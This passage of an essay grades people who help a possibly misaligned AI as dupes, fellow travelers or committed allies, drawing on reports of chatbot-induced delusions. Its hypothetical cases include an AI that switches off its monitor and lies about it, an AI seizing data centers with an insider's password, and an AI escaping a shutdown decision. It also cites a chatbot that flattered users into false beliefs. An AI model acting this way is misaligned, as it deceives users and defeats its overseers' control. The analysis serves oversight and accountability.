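A good first test for telling lawful advocacy from covert help is whether the plan depends on the company not finding out, as James's did. A petition works only if the company hears about it. Even if a misaligned AI would benefit from what the campaigners want, they leave the decision to people who can refuse, as OpenAI eventually did.

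The campaigners could have known the model might be harmful. The OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026) lists eight lawsuits alleging that the model's overly affirming answers contributed to suicides and mental health crises. A campaigner might reasonably doubt those allegations, or think the model helped more people than it hurt. If she dismissed them only because its answers to her had always been kind, she reasoned like a fellow traveler, though she did nothing in secret.

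*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. This is a reason to build models differently, but it hardly justifies suspecting their users.

### Illness and choice

Lopez thinks psychosis is the exception among her cases, but some people who try to help a chatbot are ill. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) describes a user who believed that OpenAI was committing genocide against conscious AIs and that its employees had to die. Those employees need protection even if the user is hardly to blame. Another user showed the chatbot articles and friends' accounts that contradicted its claims. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that uncovering a secret had put them in danger. Willful blindness means avoiding contrary evidence, and this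 user had gone looking for it.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which even a perfectly rational user can end up with false beliefs if a chatbot keeps agreeing with her. Limiting the chatbot to true statements doesn't fully prevent this, and neither does warning her about flattery. So picking up a false belief from a chatbot doesn't prove that someone was lazy or wanted to believe it, though either may be true of real users.

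Careful planning doesn't rule out illness either. James kept secrets and followed technical instructions for weeks for a goal that rested on a delusion. Allan Brooks, a Toronto recruiter, reported losing sleep and missing meals during his own three-week episode with ChatGPT. Such signs are a reason to ask a clinician before judging anyone's loyalties.

The woman in the test case posts openly, but she is trying to put her AI beyond the reach of the company that runs it. How much she contributes is uncertain, because a text that describes a persona is not a copy of the model, though another model may imitate the persona. On a strict reading, she is already an ally, because she is knowingly helping the AI outlast the company's decision to shut it down. But survival is usually a means to some other goal, and she seems not to have asked what the AI's goal is. An AI's attempt to escape its makers'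 control is a reason to worry, but she responded by trying to rescue it.

That makes her a fellow traveler, though confidence in this judgment is low because she may be ill or may never have understood what the texts were for. She would be a committed ally if she had learned that the AI meant to manipulate other users and had kept spreading the texts to help it do so.

### Three warnings for the engineer

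Early warnings can be hard to recognize. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that in March 2025, OpenAI's leaders received an influx of puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Each email, read on its own, could have been mistaken for a compliment.

Suppose the engineer in the test case gets these warnings:

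- **March 3:** The program that monitors the AI stops for eleven minutes. Two unrelated programs crashed the same morning, so he concludes that a server failed, and reports it.
- **April 14:** The monitor stops again, and the log shows that the AI sent the command. He decides that it was clearing disk space, but doesn't check whether the disk was full.
- **May 20:** A colleague writes that she has caught the AI lying about the monitor and offers to show him the records. He asks her not to send them until after the launch, then signs the safety review.

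Suppose he started with a 1% suspicion that the AI was misaligned. If the March warning was twice as likely to come from a misaligned AI as from a safe one, his suspicion should have risen to about 2%, and he could reasonably carry on. If the April warning was ten times as likely, his suspicion should have risen from there to about 17%, which is far too high to skip an easy check.

In March he made an honest mistake. In April he probably deceived himself, if his hopes for the launch kept him from testing a convenient explanation. By May he was willfully blind, because he seems to have thought that the AI had lied, and he took a deliberate step to avoid the proof.

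He has been a fellow traveler since April. He is more to blame after May, but he still doesn't want the AI to get its way. Confidence should be moderate, because an engineer might have made the April mistake from tiredness alone. The verdict would change if he had shown the April log to a reviewer with no stake in the launch and been told the command was routine. His reply in May might then have come from impatience with a question he thought he had settled.

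### Three motives for the insider

The insider is a committed ally because she understood what the AI would do with the access, nobody threatened her, and she wanted it to win. The judge can be very confident only because the description includes her wishes, which a real access log wouldn't show.

Suppose Anna, Beth and Clara each give an AI the same password, knowing the AI will use it to seize control of their company's data centers. Only Beth and Clara are allies, even though Anna also knows what the AI will do.

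Anna helps the AI for $200,000, which she keeps whether or not it succeeds. She doesn't care about the outcome, so she is a knowing helper who fits none of the three grades. If the AI had instead promised her a high position once it was in charge, she would need it to win, and would be an ally for selfish reasons.

Beth loves the AI and wants it to achieve its aim, whatever that is, even if she would have chosen a different one. If she gave it the password only so that it would keep talking to her, she would be closer to Anna, because she would be helping in exchange for company.

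Clara thinks everyone would be better off if the AI ruled. She is an ally even if she is sincere and unselfish. Her motive may affect how much we blame her, but she has also decided for everyone else without asking them.

Anna might stop if she got a better offer, and Clara might stop if she saw evidence that the AI would rule badly. That evidence might have no effect on Beth. Their employer should take away all three women's access without waiting to find out why each is helping.

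The verdict on the insider would change if there were proof that the AI had threatened to kill her child. Messages in which she cheered the AI on would then be weak evidence of what she wanted.

### Changing grades and withdrawing

A person's grade can change from one act to the next. Suppose the courier delivers three packages, learns that the AI is using them in a theft that nobody authorized, and delivers a fourth. He was a dupe for the first three, and learning the truth later doesn't make him guilty of them. For the fourth, he is a fellow traveler if he has talked himself out of believing what he learned, and an ally if he hopes that the theft succeeds. If he believes it and only wants the fee, he is in Anna's position.

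People move in the other direction too. James stopped after he recognized himself in a newspaper article about Brooks, whom ChatGPT had convinced that he had made a dangerous mathematical discovery. Brooks had asked ChatGPT several times whether the discovery was real, and it had reassured him. He began to lose his belief in it when he asked Google's Gemini instead. CivAI quotes a Reddit user who had believed for six months that an AI was conscious, and who stopped believing it after a newer model from another company challenged the idea. When the user confronted ChatGPT, it said that it had only been trying to please. Lopez suspects that this answer was also an attempt to please, so a chatbot's admission that it misled someone may be no more reliable than its earlier reassurances.

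About half of the accounts Lopez was tracking stopped posting about spirals after OpenAI first removed GPT-4o. Some of those users may have changed their minds about helping the AI, but others may have stopped only because they lost access to it.

The law usually requires more than stopping. Under the Model Penal Code, an accomplice can escape liability if he ends his involvement before the crime and either makes his earlier help useless, warns the police in time or otherwise makes a proper effort to prevent it. What a person has to do depends on what remains of their help. James could simply stop, because his computer held no part of ChatGPT. The woman should take down her texts and warn the forums where she posted them, since other people may have made copies. The engineer has to retract his signature on the safety review, because it stays there even if he moves to another team. The insider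 may not be able to take back what the AI has already copied, so she has to tell her employer immediately, even if she goes to prison for it.

A person can withdraw their help before their feelings have changed. James and Brooks now moderate a support group of around 200 people. Another moderator told NPR that the hardest conversations are with members who have just recovered but still speak of their chatbot with reverence. A judge who mistakes this reverence for continued help may drive them back to the chatbot. CivAI quotes one user who said that, after being bullied on a forum, they isolated themselves and talked almost only to AI.

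On the original descriptions, with the engineer's three warnings added, the six questions have these answers:

| | Courier | Maintainer | Chatbot user | Engineer | Insider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | Small | Large | Uncertain | Large | Large |
| Understood the aim? | No | No | Partly | Suspected it by May | Yes |
| Avoided finding out? | No | Probably not | Possibly | Yes, in May | No |
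| Justification | None needed | "It's a routine fix" | "I'm rescuing it" | "It's a glitch" | "It should win" |
| Free to refuse? | Yes | Yes, though under pressure | Yes, unless ill | Yes | Yes |
| Shared the purpose? | No | No | Only its survival | No | Yes |
| Verdict | Dupe | Dupe | Fellow traveler | Fellow traveler | Committed ally |
| Confidence | High | Moderate | Low | Moderate | High |
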